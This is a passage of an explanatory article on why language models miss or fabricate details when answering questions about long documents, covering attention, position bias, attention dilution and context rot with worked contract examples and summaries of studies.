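# Fabricated details from degraded recall in long contexts

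## How a model reads a long text, and the ways it can answer wrongly

A large language model is a program that predicts what text comes next from the text before it. People use these models to answer questions about long documents, such as contracts, case files and technical manuals. The answers are often correct, but a model sometimes misses a fact that is in the document, and sometimes gives a name, date or figure that is not in it, in the same tone as a correct answer. Researchers usually call these inventions hallucinations, a term that also covers mistakes about the world in general. The term "fabricated detail" is narrower and means a specific answer that the model presents as coming from the text but that the text does not support.

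Take a supply contract of 200 pages. A clause on page 100 lets the customer end the agreement without cause on 90 days' written notice, but only after the first anniversary. A manager gives a model the whole contract and asks how much notice the customer must give. Five kinds of answer can come back:

- the right value: 90 days' written notice, at any time after the first anniversary;
- part of it: 90 days, with no mention of the anniversary;
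- a real value from another clause: 30 days, which on page 62 is the time a party has to remedy a breach;
- an invented value: 60 days, a period that appears nowhere in the contract;
- "the contract does not say".

A model abstains when it answers that something is unknown or not in the text, whether or not that is correct. Here it is wrong, because page 100 has the answer. The 30 days is strictly a fabricated detail too, since no clause supports it as an answer about ending the agreement. It deserves its own label because a reader can trace it to page 62, unlike the 60 days, which has no source.

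In experiments, models have given partial, misplaced and invented answers. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside long unrelated text and asked models for it. In many runs, they first disabled parts of the model. Some answers mentioned the sandwich but not the park. Others repeated irrelevant material from the surrounding text, and others were invented, such as advice to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

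Models also make mistakes about notice periods in real contracts. The legal-software company Onit compared its own extraction model with five leading general models on 24 contracts, each supplied in full. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general models had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.77 on the notice needed for termination. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a clause or reports one wrongly. The same models all scored above 0.92 on governing law. A contract normally has one governing law but may have half a dozen notice periods, which probably explains part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because four of the five models scored a perfect 1.0 on the notice needed to stop a renewal. The exact scores are not very reliable because the test used so few contracts.

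### Tokens, the context window and attention

Software cuts a text into tokens before a model processes it. A token can be a whole word, a piece of one or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average at about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, the contract is about 80,000 tokens long, and the notice clause is about 40,000 tokens in. The rate varies between models. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on its older models and about 555,000 on its newer ones, so the same contract would be nearly 110,000 tokens long on the newer models.

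A model's context is all the text available to it when it answers: the contract, the question, any instructions, and whatever part of the answer it has already written. The context window is the most text it can take. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for every current Claude model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. The contract fills roughly a tenth of either window, so page 100 fits, and a wrong answer must have another cause.

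Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, which the model updates layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a whole model around it, and nearly all language models now follow their design. The working unit is the attention head. For the token that the model is currently processing, a head computes a query, which works like a search request. Each token also has a key, which the head compares with the query, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The comparison is a multiplication of the two lists, number by number, with the products added up and scaled down. It yields one relevance score per token. The head then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into weights by a formula called softmax:

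$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The head multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results and passes on the total.

In an example with only three tokens, the "90" of the notice clause scores 4, the "30" of the breach clause scores 2, and an unrelated word scores 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the head passes on mostly the "90". If the notice clause is deleted, the other two scores stay the same, but their weights rise to 0.881 and 0.119. The breach clause now supplies most of what the head passes on, although it is no more relevant to the question than before. Softmax measures each token's relevance only relative to the other tokens, so subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the weights unchanged. Because the weights always sum to 1, they do not show on their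 own whether the best match was a good one.

This arithmetic describes one head. The original design had eight in each layer, current models have far more, and another part of the network could still carry a trace of a poor match. But the arithmetic suggests why absence is harder to detect than presence. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can tell what is missing from a text, offers a similar hypothesis, that a head can attend to information that is there but not to a gap. It found that models improved consistently when a visible placeholder marked where something was missing. A contract that lacks a notice clause has no such placeholder. To answer that the contract does not say, a model has to rely on the fact that none of the 80,000 tokens matched, and no single token carries that information.

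The order of the text also matters, because when a model generates text, each head can draw only on the current token and the ones before it. If the question comes after the contract, the model has processed page 100 before any part of the question appears, so it can search for the notice clause only as it processes the question and writes its answer. From here on, "recall" means both finding a fact in the context and using it.

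### One token at a time

In its last step, the model applies softmax again, this time across every token it could write next, to give each a probability. The system picks one, usually from the most probable, adds it to the context and repeats the process for the next token.

Suppose the answer so far reads "The notice period is". If the attention heads have carried the clause forward, "90" might have a probability of 0.9. If they have not, the probabilities must still sum to one, so more goes to other candidates: perhaps 0.40 for "30", 0.25 for "60", 0.15 for "90" and 0.05 for "not", the beginning of "not stated". These figures are illustrative, but whatever the figures, the model produces some token, and even the signal to stop writing is a token that competes with the others. Abstention is one candidate among many, and the model does not default to it when recall fails. The probability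 of abstaining also depends on the words already written. A number is the natural continuation of "The notice period is", whereas an answer that opens with "I could not find" has largely committed to abstaining.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the user may not see it. A model can use this reasoning to quote the clause or go through the contract's notice provisions one by one, which may well help. But the model generates the reasoning the same way it generates the visible answer, so a wrong figure can enter the reasoning just as easily. Training largely determines how likely a model is to abstain, and on one account models guess because common tests score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer.

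A figure like 60 comes partly from the rest of the contract and partly from training. What a model learned in training and can state without any document is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text. Some of that text is contracts, and training on them gives a model a strong bias toward the terms contracts usually contain.

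In *Generative Gap Filling*, law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the remaining text. Lay readers predicted the term correctly about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. The professors estimated that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and the rest from the wording of the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the parties had chosen a commercially normal term, and right about 60% of the time when the choice was unusual.

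This makes recall harder to measure. A model that has failed to find the notice clause may still answer "90 days" and be correct, so a right answer does not prove that recall worked. The guess is least reliable for unusual terms, which are the ones a lawyer most needs to look up. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, avoided this measurement problem by inserting made-up facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels, so that a model could get them only from the text it was given.

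A model may also answer from expectation when the relevant clause is in the text. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) had four models extract 41 types of clause from 510 commercial contracts and told them to use only the contract text. When a model located a numeric clause, such as a cap on liability, it got the content wrong 67% to 74% of the time. Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute these errors to expectations from training, such as that caps are usually $5 million or $10 million. Their evidence is indirect, since it rests on the errors persisting even though the prompt spelled out what did not count as each type of clause. They did not test whether the wrong figures were the common ones.

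### A missed fact and an absent fact

Suppose the contract has no clause on ending the agreement without cause. The right answer is then that the contract gives no period, and any specific period is fabricated, including the 30 days from page 62. This is called an absent-fact question, and the fabrication rate is the share of such questions that get a specific answer. With a missed fact, the answer is in the text but the model fails to use it. Someone who receives the answer "60 days" cannot tell whether the fact was missed or absent. The two cases may look alike inside the model, since in both no strong match reaches the answer. A better search can recover a missed fact, but when the fact is absent, the only correct response is to abstain.

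Studies often don't separate the two. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 19 models from mid-2025 questions about contracts, such as "What is the notice period required to terminate renewal?" In 70% of the 4,128 pairs of contract and question, the contract had no relevant clause, so the right answer was "no related clause". Where a clause did exist, the paper's main score counts a partial quotation, a passage from the wrong place and a false "no related clause" as the same error. The paper also reports the rate of false denials separately, at 7.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. It calls Gemma's result impressive, but Gemma's F1 was 0.188, among the lowest in the study, and a model can avoid false denials by nearly always quoting something.

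Yadav and Gurugubelli keep the errors apart:

| Model | Absent clauses reported as present | Present clauses reported as absent | Located clauses with wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 50.9% |
| qwen3-32b | 13.4% | 10.8% | 52.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 51.8% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 7.7% | 18.0% | 56.5% |

The last column looks alarming partly because the marking was strict. A language model marked the answers, and nobody checked its marks against those of human markers. It failed any answer that dropped or added a condition, so "90 days" without the anniversary would count as wrong.

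The other two columns are more informative, with inventions falling and false denials rising at every row from top to bottom. Four models is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the models differed mainly in how readily they give an answer, and much less in how well they distinguish a contract that has the clause from one that doesn't.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of made-up facts, so that each question's answer, or lack of one, was known. Some questions asked about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents. Others asked for an item that one particular document leaves out, as with the contract that has no notice clause. In one comparison, on documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, two large Qwen models had almost the same overall accuracy (89.8% and 89.3%), but one invented answers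 to 14.9% of the questions about absent facts and the other to 22.8%. Readiness to answer may not fully explain this difference. Roig concludes that finding facts and not inventing them are distinct capabilities.

To do both well, a model would need some internal difference between having found the clause and not having found it, and that difference would have to influence the answer. If such a difference exists when recall fails, training could teach the model to abstain in those cases and answer in the rest. If it doesn't, pressure to abstain can only make the model abstain more often on all facts, including those that are in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili observed something close to this in ChatGPT-5-mini. When instructed to admit that the text did not contain the answer, it invented less, but it also refused more often to state facts that were there.

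## Where the fact sits: why the middle of a text is recalled worst

The notice clause in the supply contract is on page 100 of 200, about the worst place it could have been for several 2023 models. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues moved the same fact to different places in the same text and found that models often used it best near the beginning or the end. In those cases, accuracy plotted against position forms a U, and researchers still call the effect "lost in the middle".

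### The 2023 experiments

The main test imitated a search system that gives a model several passages to read. It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that could be answered from Wikipedia. For each question, the researchers assembled 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. Exactly one contained the answer, and the rest were distractors, passages that resemble the needed one but do not answer the question. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage and counted a response as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it. For comparison, they also asked the questions with only the answer passage, and with no passages, so that the model had only its parametric knowledge.

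The table gives the accuracy of four models with 20 passages, by the place of the answer passage:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% | 76.1% |
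| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% | 81.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points when the answer moved from first place to tenth. With the answer in tenth place, it scored slightly lower than with no passages at all. With 30 passages, a version with a longer context window fell to 50.5%. The other three models scored higher with the passages than without them, wherever the answer was. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points across positions, and LongChat's curve is closer to a slope than a U.

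When a model scores lower with the passages than without them, the passages have made it miss some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Liu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from their results how many of the wrong responses were names taken from a distractor, how many were inventions and how many were abstentions.

The texts were short by current standards, with twenty passages coming to about 2,900 tokens, or seven pages of the contract. When a text fitted in the context windows of both versions of a model, the version with the longer window scored almost the same as the other.

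The researchers also tested simpler explanations. Models might have learned that search results come in order of relevance, so they shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. The U remained, though accuracy fell slightly for answers at the very beginning. It also remained when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which made the task easier. MPT-30B had a larger gap before it was trained to follow instructions (nearly 10 points) than after (about 4), so that training was not the cause.

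A second test replaced language with a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. The other models struggled with the longer lists, mostly with pairs in the middle, and the worst score was 45.6%. When the researchers put the request before the list as well as after it, every model became nearly perfect. This fits the fact that models process text in order, because a model that has already seen the request can look for the right pair as it goes through the list. But the same change barely helped with the Wikipedia passages, so choosing one passage among twenty similar ones must involve another difficulty.

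### Why early text has an advantage

Most explanations begin with causal masking, the rule that no token can draw on later ones. Every later token can draw on the first one, which gives the first token an advantage that compounds with each layer.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mix of all three. The second layer averages these results, in which the first token is still pure, the second is half first token, and the third is one-third first token. The average of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 is 0.61, so the first token makes up 61% of the third token's content after two layers. The second token makes up 28%, and the third token's original content makes up 11%. After another layer, the shares are 79%, 18% and 4%.

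Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens even when attention is uneven. (They are not the team that hid the sandwich sentence.) Let $P_t(j)$ be the share of token $j$ in the content of some later token after $t$ layers. As $t$ grows, $P_t(1)$ approaches 1, and for every other token

$$P_t(j) \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

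where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks with every layer, and it shrinks faster for later tokens. Because softmax weights are always positive, no layer can cut the first token off completely, however irrelevant it is, and the proof depends on this.

The theorem also offers an explanation for attention sinks, which are early tokens, usually the first, that receive much attention regardless of their content. In some model designs, each token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. Earlier experiments had found that the sink in such models is still the first token of the text, not the first token of each window. In other designs, every token can attend to a whole opening block, and the entire block acts as a sink. Wu and colleagues proved matching results for both designs.

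Their model includes only the attention part of each network layer. Taken literally, it implies that the output of a deep enough network would depend only on the first token. Real networks with 80 layers don't behave this way, so something must counteract this effect.

### Why recent text has an advantage

One counterweight is position encoding, which is how a model accounts for where tokens are. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each relevance score. Another popular method, rotary position encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Wu and colleagues show that this can also lower the weights of distant tokens, though much more gently.

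A distance penalty can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose an attention head is processing a question at the end of the contract, and the "90" on page 100 scores 4 while the "45" of a payment term on page 198 scores 2. Between these two, the "90" gets 88% of the weight. If the distance penalty lowers the score of the "90" by three points and barely changes that of the "45", the scores become 1 and 2, and the "45" gets 73% of the weight.

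Wu and colleagues worked out what happens when masking and a distance penalty act together. With $t$ layers and a penalty of $m$ per token of distance, the influence of a token $x$ places back is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes by which the token's content can travel up through the layers, and the second is the penalty. Their product is largest at about $x = t/(e^m-1)$, which is roughly 3,200 tokens back for 32 layers and a penalty of 0.01. Adding layers moves this peak towards the start of the text, and increasing the penalty moves it towards the end. If the peak falls in between, the middle is the best place for a fact. Because the formula has only one peak, masking and a distance penalty alone don't produce a U-shaped recall curve.

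The missing factor may be the residual connection. Each layer adds its output to what the token already carried, so part of every token's content passes upward unmixed. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, represent a layer as a weighted average in which a token keeps its own content with weight $1-\lambda$ and takes in the attention mix with weight $\lambda$. Multiplying the layers together gives the influence of each input token on the final position, where the model predicts the next token. They prove that masking moves influence towards the start as layers are added, while stronger residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. The proofs assume that later tokens attend, on the whole, to later positions, which was almost always true of the averaged attention patterns they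 used.

They then compared the predictions with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured a token's influence by calculating how strongly a tiny change to it would alter the probability of the predicted next token. The measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped. The average error was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for the theory with residual connections, on a scale where 0 means that prediction and measurement match and 1 means that all the influence is at the opposite end from the prediction.

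That is a close fit, but the main comparison used texts of 256 tokens, less than a page of the contract. It also concerns influence on the next token rather than recall, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to recall accuracy for future work.

### The U-shape before training

Herasimchyk and colleagues took the values of $\lambda$ from trained models, so their U could partly result from training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) avoids this by calculating the profile for a network with random weights. Random queries and keys are no more likely to match at one position than at another, so on average each token spreads its attention evenly, as in the three-token example. Rotary position encoding makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a random list of numbers leaves it just as random.

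For a network of $H$ layers with attention weight $\alpha$, and positions $x$ running from 0 at the start of a long text to 1 at the end, the influence at each position is

$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{(\ln \frac{1}{x})^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

The first term is the part of the last token's own content that passes unmixed through every layer, and $\delta$ places all of it on that token. The sum covers the routes that go through attention in $r$ of the $H$ layers, and it grows without limit towards the start of the text.

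Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, using random weights and texts of 2,048 tokens. The formula's ranking of positions by influence matched the measured ranking almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99. Switching off the rotary encoding changed almost nothing. The trained version of the model also showed the U, but deeper, with the ratio of highest to lowest influence rising from about 100 to about 1,000.

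At least part of the bias therefore exists before a model has learned anything. But the formula's U is very lopsided. With 24 layers and an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.1, the last token alone has 8% of all the influence. If an even share is 1, a token 1% of the way into the text has 7.4 and one halfway through has 0.46. The lowest share, 0.21, is just before the last token, not in the middle. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the final token belonged to the prompt, not to any passage, so an untrained network of this kind would give the last passage no advantage.

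Chowdhury found that in the trained model, the last token's advantage spread back over the final 10% to 15% of the text, where a last passage would be. The bias toward early text could therefore come from the model's design alone, but the bias toward late text seems to need training, at least in models with rotary encoding.

Chowdhury's derivation leaves out each layer's normalization and its feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. He does not claim that training could never remove the bias, or that influence measures recall directly.

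### The demands of the training data

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, look for the cause in what a model is trained to remember. They borrowed their tasks from research on human memory, where people tend to remember the first and last items of a list best. Starting from random weights, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters on lists of 64 nouns. In one task the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, in another it had to repeat only the last one to seven words, and in a third it had to do both.

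Models trained to repeat the whole list did so almost perfectly and tended to begin with the first word. Models trained to repeat the last few words recalled the very end of the list best. After training on both tasks, the GPT-2 models' recall of the whole list was U-shaped, lowest in the middle. The Llama model stayed almost flawless at every position, but it now tended to begin its answers from either end of the list.

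Training rewarded recall of the last words more often, which explains the advantage of the end. The advantage of the start is more puzzling, since repeating the whole list requires every position equally. To find out why it occurs, the researchers trained two other kinds of network on the whole-list task. A recurrent network, which processes a text strictly in order, recalled the beginning best. T5, whose encoder lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, recalled all positions about equally well. This supports the idea that better recall of early text depends on one-way processing.

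They also disrupted the attention layers that contained strong sinks. When the task was to recall the whole list, the models no longer favoured the start and recall got worse, in some models at every position. Recall hardly changed when the task was to recall only the last few words. Sinks may therefore help with tasks that need the whole text. The intervention was imprecise, though, because it disrupted entire layers, which do more than direct attention to a sink.

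A list of 64 nouns is very different from a contract of 80,000 tokens. The account also assumes that ordinary training text has a similar mix of predictions, with many that depend on the last few words and some that depend on anything earlier. That is plausible, but the experiments don't measure it.

### Which observations would separate the explanations

In all of these accounts, causal masking favours early text. The accounts differ on whether the network's design alone is enough to make recall worse in the middle, or whether the training data must also contribute.

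The most direct test would be to train a standard network on text where the needed fact is equally likely to be anywhere, then measure recall by position. If recall still sagged in the middle, the design alone would be enough to cause it. Small experiments suggest the sag would disappear. Wu and colleagues trained tiny attention-only networks on sequences of eight items. When answers were spread evenly, the networks favoured early items, more so with more layers, but did not show the U-shaped pattern. The U appeared when the training data placed the answer at the first or last position. In experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, a Llama model, which uses causal masking, recalled whole lists almost perfectly, but the lists were short, and recall might have been weaker in a longer text.

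Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, a model that reads in both directions. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the fact's position as long as the text stayed within the 2,048-token length used in training, but the U-shaped curve appeared with longer texts. Causal masking can't be the cause, since the part of Flan-UL2 that processes the passages has no such mask. The curve may be a separate problem that arises when a text is longer than any in training.

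The masking account also predicts that deeper networks favour early text more. Liu and colleagues found that the smallest Llama-2 model favoured only the end of the text, while the two larger ones favoured both the beginning and the end over the middle. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because the larger models have more layers but are also larger in other ways.

We still lack evidence linking influence to recall. Herasimchyk and colleagues strengthened and weakened attention relative to the residual connections in six models, and influence shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. Someone could test the link by repeating this experiment while asking the models for facts at different depths in the text. If recall shifted along with influence, the structural theory would explain the errors; otherwise, the U-shaped pattern of influence would be real but mostly harmless.

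There is some reason to expect a mixture of the two. A fact needs only enough influence to beat the other candidates for the answer, not as much as the first token of the text has. In the example of the notice period and the payment term, the distance penalty mattered because the "45" was a close competitor. Without such a competitor, the model might have recalled the "90" from almost anywhere in the text. If this is right, position should matter little for a distinctive fact and more for a fact among near-duplicates.

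### How strong the effect is in recent models

In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-passage design on newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and the worst position was 2.1 points for both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model. The gap for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023 was 22 points. Most of the curves still had a faint U shape.

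A gap of two points is only about ten questions out of 500, and the best and worst of five scores will usually differ even if position has no effect. For the strongest models in English, the curve is close to flat. It is less flat in other languages. Both DeepSeek models had gaps of more than 6 points in Arabic, though GPT-5.2 stayed below 3 in every language.

The curve was flatter still when the DeepSeek models could write out their reasoning first. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which reasoning had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38% of them and had not cited the most relevant passage in 28%. The benefit seems to come largely from comparing passages.

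Part of the measured improvement since 2023 is probably due to the new test being easier. Li and colleagues filled the stack with random passages from the same dataset, whereas the main 2023 test used passages that a search program had picked because they resembled the question.

*Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025), a Google study of the company's own Gemini 2.5 Flash, found an even flatter result. McKinnon spread 20 invented snippets of dialogue evenly through the scripts of the sitcom *Friends*, such as one in which Monica says her favourite ice cream is honey lavender. The model, with its reasoning mode switched off, answered all 26 questions about them correctly at every length tested, up to 92% of its window of about a million tokens. With only 26 questions, the true miss rate at any single length could still be as high as about 11%. The scripts also contained nothing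 that competed with the snippets, such as a line giving Monica a different favourite flavour.

Studies with more demanding material still find that position matters, but performance often doesn't follow a U-shaped curve. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested models on records returned by software, such as lists of flights, that ran to 80,000 tokens, the length of the supply contract. Models did better when the right record was nearer the end, and their performance varied with position by between 5% (GPT-4o) and 75% (Mistral-large). *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) asked questions about computer code in contexts of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models did better when the relevant code was near the end, particularly with COBOL, an old business language. With Java, the strongest models' performance stayed fairly stable as the context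 grew.

*HELMET* (2024) tested an earlier generation of models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that they also generally did best with text near the end. In long inputs, they often recalled a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start. So the U-shaped pattern that Liu and colleagues found in texts of a few thousand tokens does not always hold. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that the shape of the bias varies with the model, the length of the text and the task. It also cites a finding by Cuconasu and colleagues that position hardly matters in practical search systems, where distractors can also occupy the favoured positions.

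A contract with half a dozen notice periods is more like a list of similar flights than a sitcom script that mentions honey lavender once. The position of the notice clause may therefore still affect the answer, but for many models page 1 could be worse than page 100.

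## How much text surrounds the fact: why accuracy falls with length

Models tend to answer less accurately as a text grows, even when it fits easily in the context window. If someone attached 500 pages of annexes to the supply contract, the notice clause would be as clear as before, but a model would have to find it among three and a half times as many tokens. Researchers disagree about whether extra tokens reduce accuracy whatever they contain, or whether accuracy falls because longer texts contain more passages that compete with the right one.

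### Attention dilution

The argument that length itself does harm begins with softmax. Suppose that one token in a text of $n$ tokens is relevant, and that an attention head scores it $D$ points above the other $n-1$, which all have the same score. Only differences between scores matter, so the others can count as zero. Each of them then adds $e^0 = 1$ to the sum that softmax divides by, and the relevant token's weight is

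$$w = \frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}$$

With $D = 10$, $e^D$ is about 22,000, so the relevant token gets more than half of the weight only if there are fewer than about 22,000 other tokens.

| Tokens in the text | Weight of the relevant token if D = 10 | D needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 32,000 | 0.41 | 10.4 |
| 80,000 (the supply contract) | 0.22 | 11.3 |
| 128,000 | 0.15 | 11.8 |
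| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

In the middle column, the relevant token has the same lead at every length, but it loses weight as the text grows because the tiny weights on the other tokens add up. Researchers call this attention dilution. To hold the weight at one half, $e^D$ must equal $n-1$, so the lead $D$ must grow as $\ln(n-1)$. Every doubling of the text adds about 0.7 to the required lead. That growth is slow, but a head that learned to score relevant tokens 7 points higher in short texts will not automatically score them 14 points higher in very long ones.

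Real irrelevant tokens do not all score the same, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to allow for this. If the irrelevant scores vary at random, $n-1$ in the formula becomes roughly $(n-1)M$, where $M$ is the average of $e^X$ and $X$ is an irrelevant token's score. The exponential magnifies high scores more than it shrinks low ones, so variation makes dilution worse. If the scores follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2, $M$ is about 7.4, and the weight at 32,000 tokens drops from 0.41 to 0.09. The lead the relevant token needs still grows with the logarithm of the length, but it starts higher.

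Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a model cannot learn a lead large enough for every length. A model has a finite vocabulary, which keeps the scores in each head between fixed limits however long the text is. If those limits are $\delta$ apart, no token's weight can exceed $e^\delta/n$, which shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens, $n$, grows. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a single head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item in sets of that size but spread its attention more evenly as the sets grew.

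The length at which trouble starts depends on $\delta$, so the theorem alone does not give it. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in two Gemma models on a piece of code of about 4,000 tokens. The average head had a spread of 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one, and the widest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7 respectively. At 4,000 tokens, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give one token at most 7% of its weight, while a spread of 14.8 would allow more than 70% even at a million tokens. The example's $D = 10$ is higher than the spread of a typical head but lower than that of the sharpest heads, which may well do most of the recall.

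### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one head, but several heads can attend to the same fact, and later layers can strengthen a faint signal. A low weight is also not always harmful. At a million tokens, 98% of the weight in the example goes to irrelevant tokens, but if their values are unrelated, they may largely cancel out in the head's sum. The 2% on the notice clause could then still determine the answer. An error would be more likely if much of the remaining weight went to a few tokens whose values all favored "30".

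*FocuSFT* (2026) also describes a training method meant to reduce the dilution of attention. On a 4,096-token sample, 13.5% of attention went to the content of the context in a model trained the usual way, compared with 41.4% in a model trained with the new method.

Designers can instead make the lead grow with the text by multiplying every score by $\gamma \ln n$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. This turns $e^D$ into $n^{\gamma D}$, which keeps up with $n$ as long as $\gamma D$ is at least 1. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in a simplified model that logarithmic growth is the critical rate. If the factor grows much more slowly, the tokens' contents blur together, and if it grows much faster, each token attends only to itself. They list Qwen among the systems that already scale scores this way.

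*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a different rate by assuming that longer texts contain more tokens that nearly match the query. The factor must then grow as $n^{2/(d-1)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in which tokens can differ. When $d$ is 128, a common head size, this grows more slowly than the logarithm over any realistic length, so the two theories differ in practice mainly if tokens vary in only a few dimensions.

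Finally, some models skip most of the text. If a head attends to only the 2,000 most promising tokens of the contract, the sum in the formula has 2,000 terms instead of 80,000. But the selection step may skip the notice clause.

### Dilution in a trained model

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed dilution inside a working model. They trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to read a collection of short documents and name the one that answers a question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. The right document supplied 91% of an important attention layer's output when there were 500 documents, but only 1% when there were 10,000. The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so content from other documents had taken the place of content from the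 right one. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

With 5,000 documents, at least one attention head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of questions, but the model identified it for only 19%. Two changes to attention recovered much of the loss at 10,000 documents. Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy to about 17%, and dropping all but the 256 most promising documents partway through the network raised it to 18.8%. Both changes counteract dilution, so these gains are good evidence that dilution was a cause of the loss.

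Dilution was probably not the only cause, because the larger collections were harder as well as longer. Each question had up to 24 near misses, documents chosen because they resembled the right one. The largest collection contained all of them, and the smallest only about 1%. A conventional search program of the same size also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%, even though it scores each document separately and so dilution cannot affect it. Google's Gemini-3-flash fell only slightly more on the same test, from 95.0% to 16.2%, so its decline is weak evidence for a large effect of length.

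### Context Rot

This decline is usually called context rot, after a report that the company Chroma published in July 2025. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on tasks designed to stay equally difficult as the text grew. Chroma had a commercial interest in the result because it sells search software that customers can use to give a model less text, but it also published its code, which lets others check the work.

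In the main experiment, the researchers hid a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked models about it, testing eight text lengths and eleven positions. For example, they asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, which the hidden sentence gave as writing every week. The researchers wrote eight versions of each hidden sentence, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. In short texts, the better models did well even with the loosely related versions. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for those versions than for the close matches. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference.

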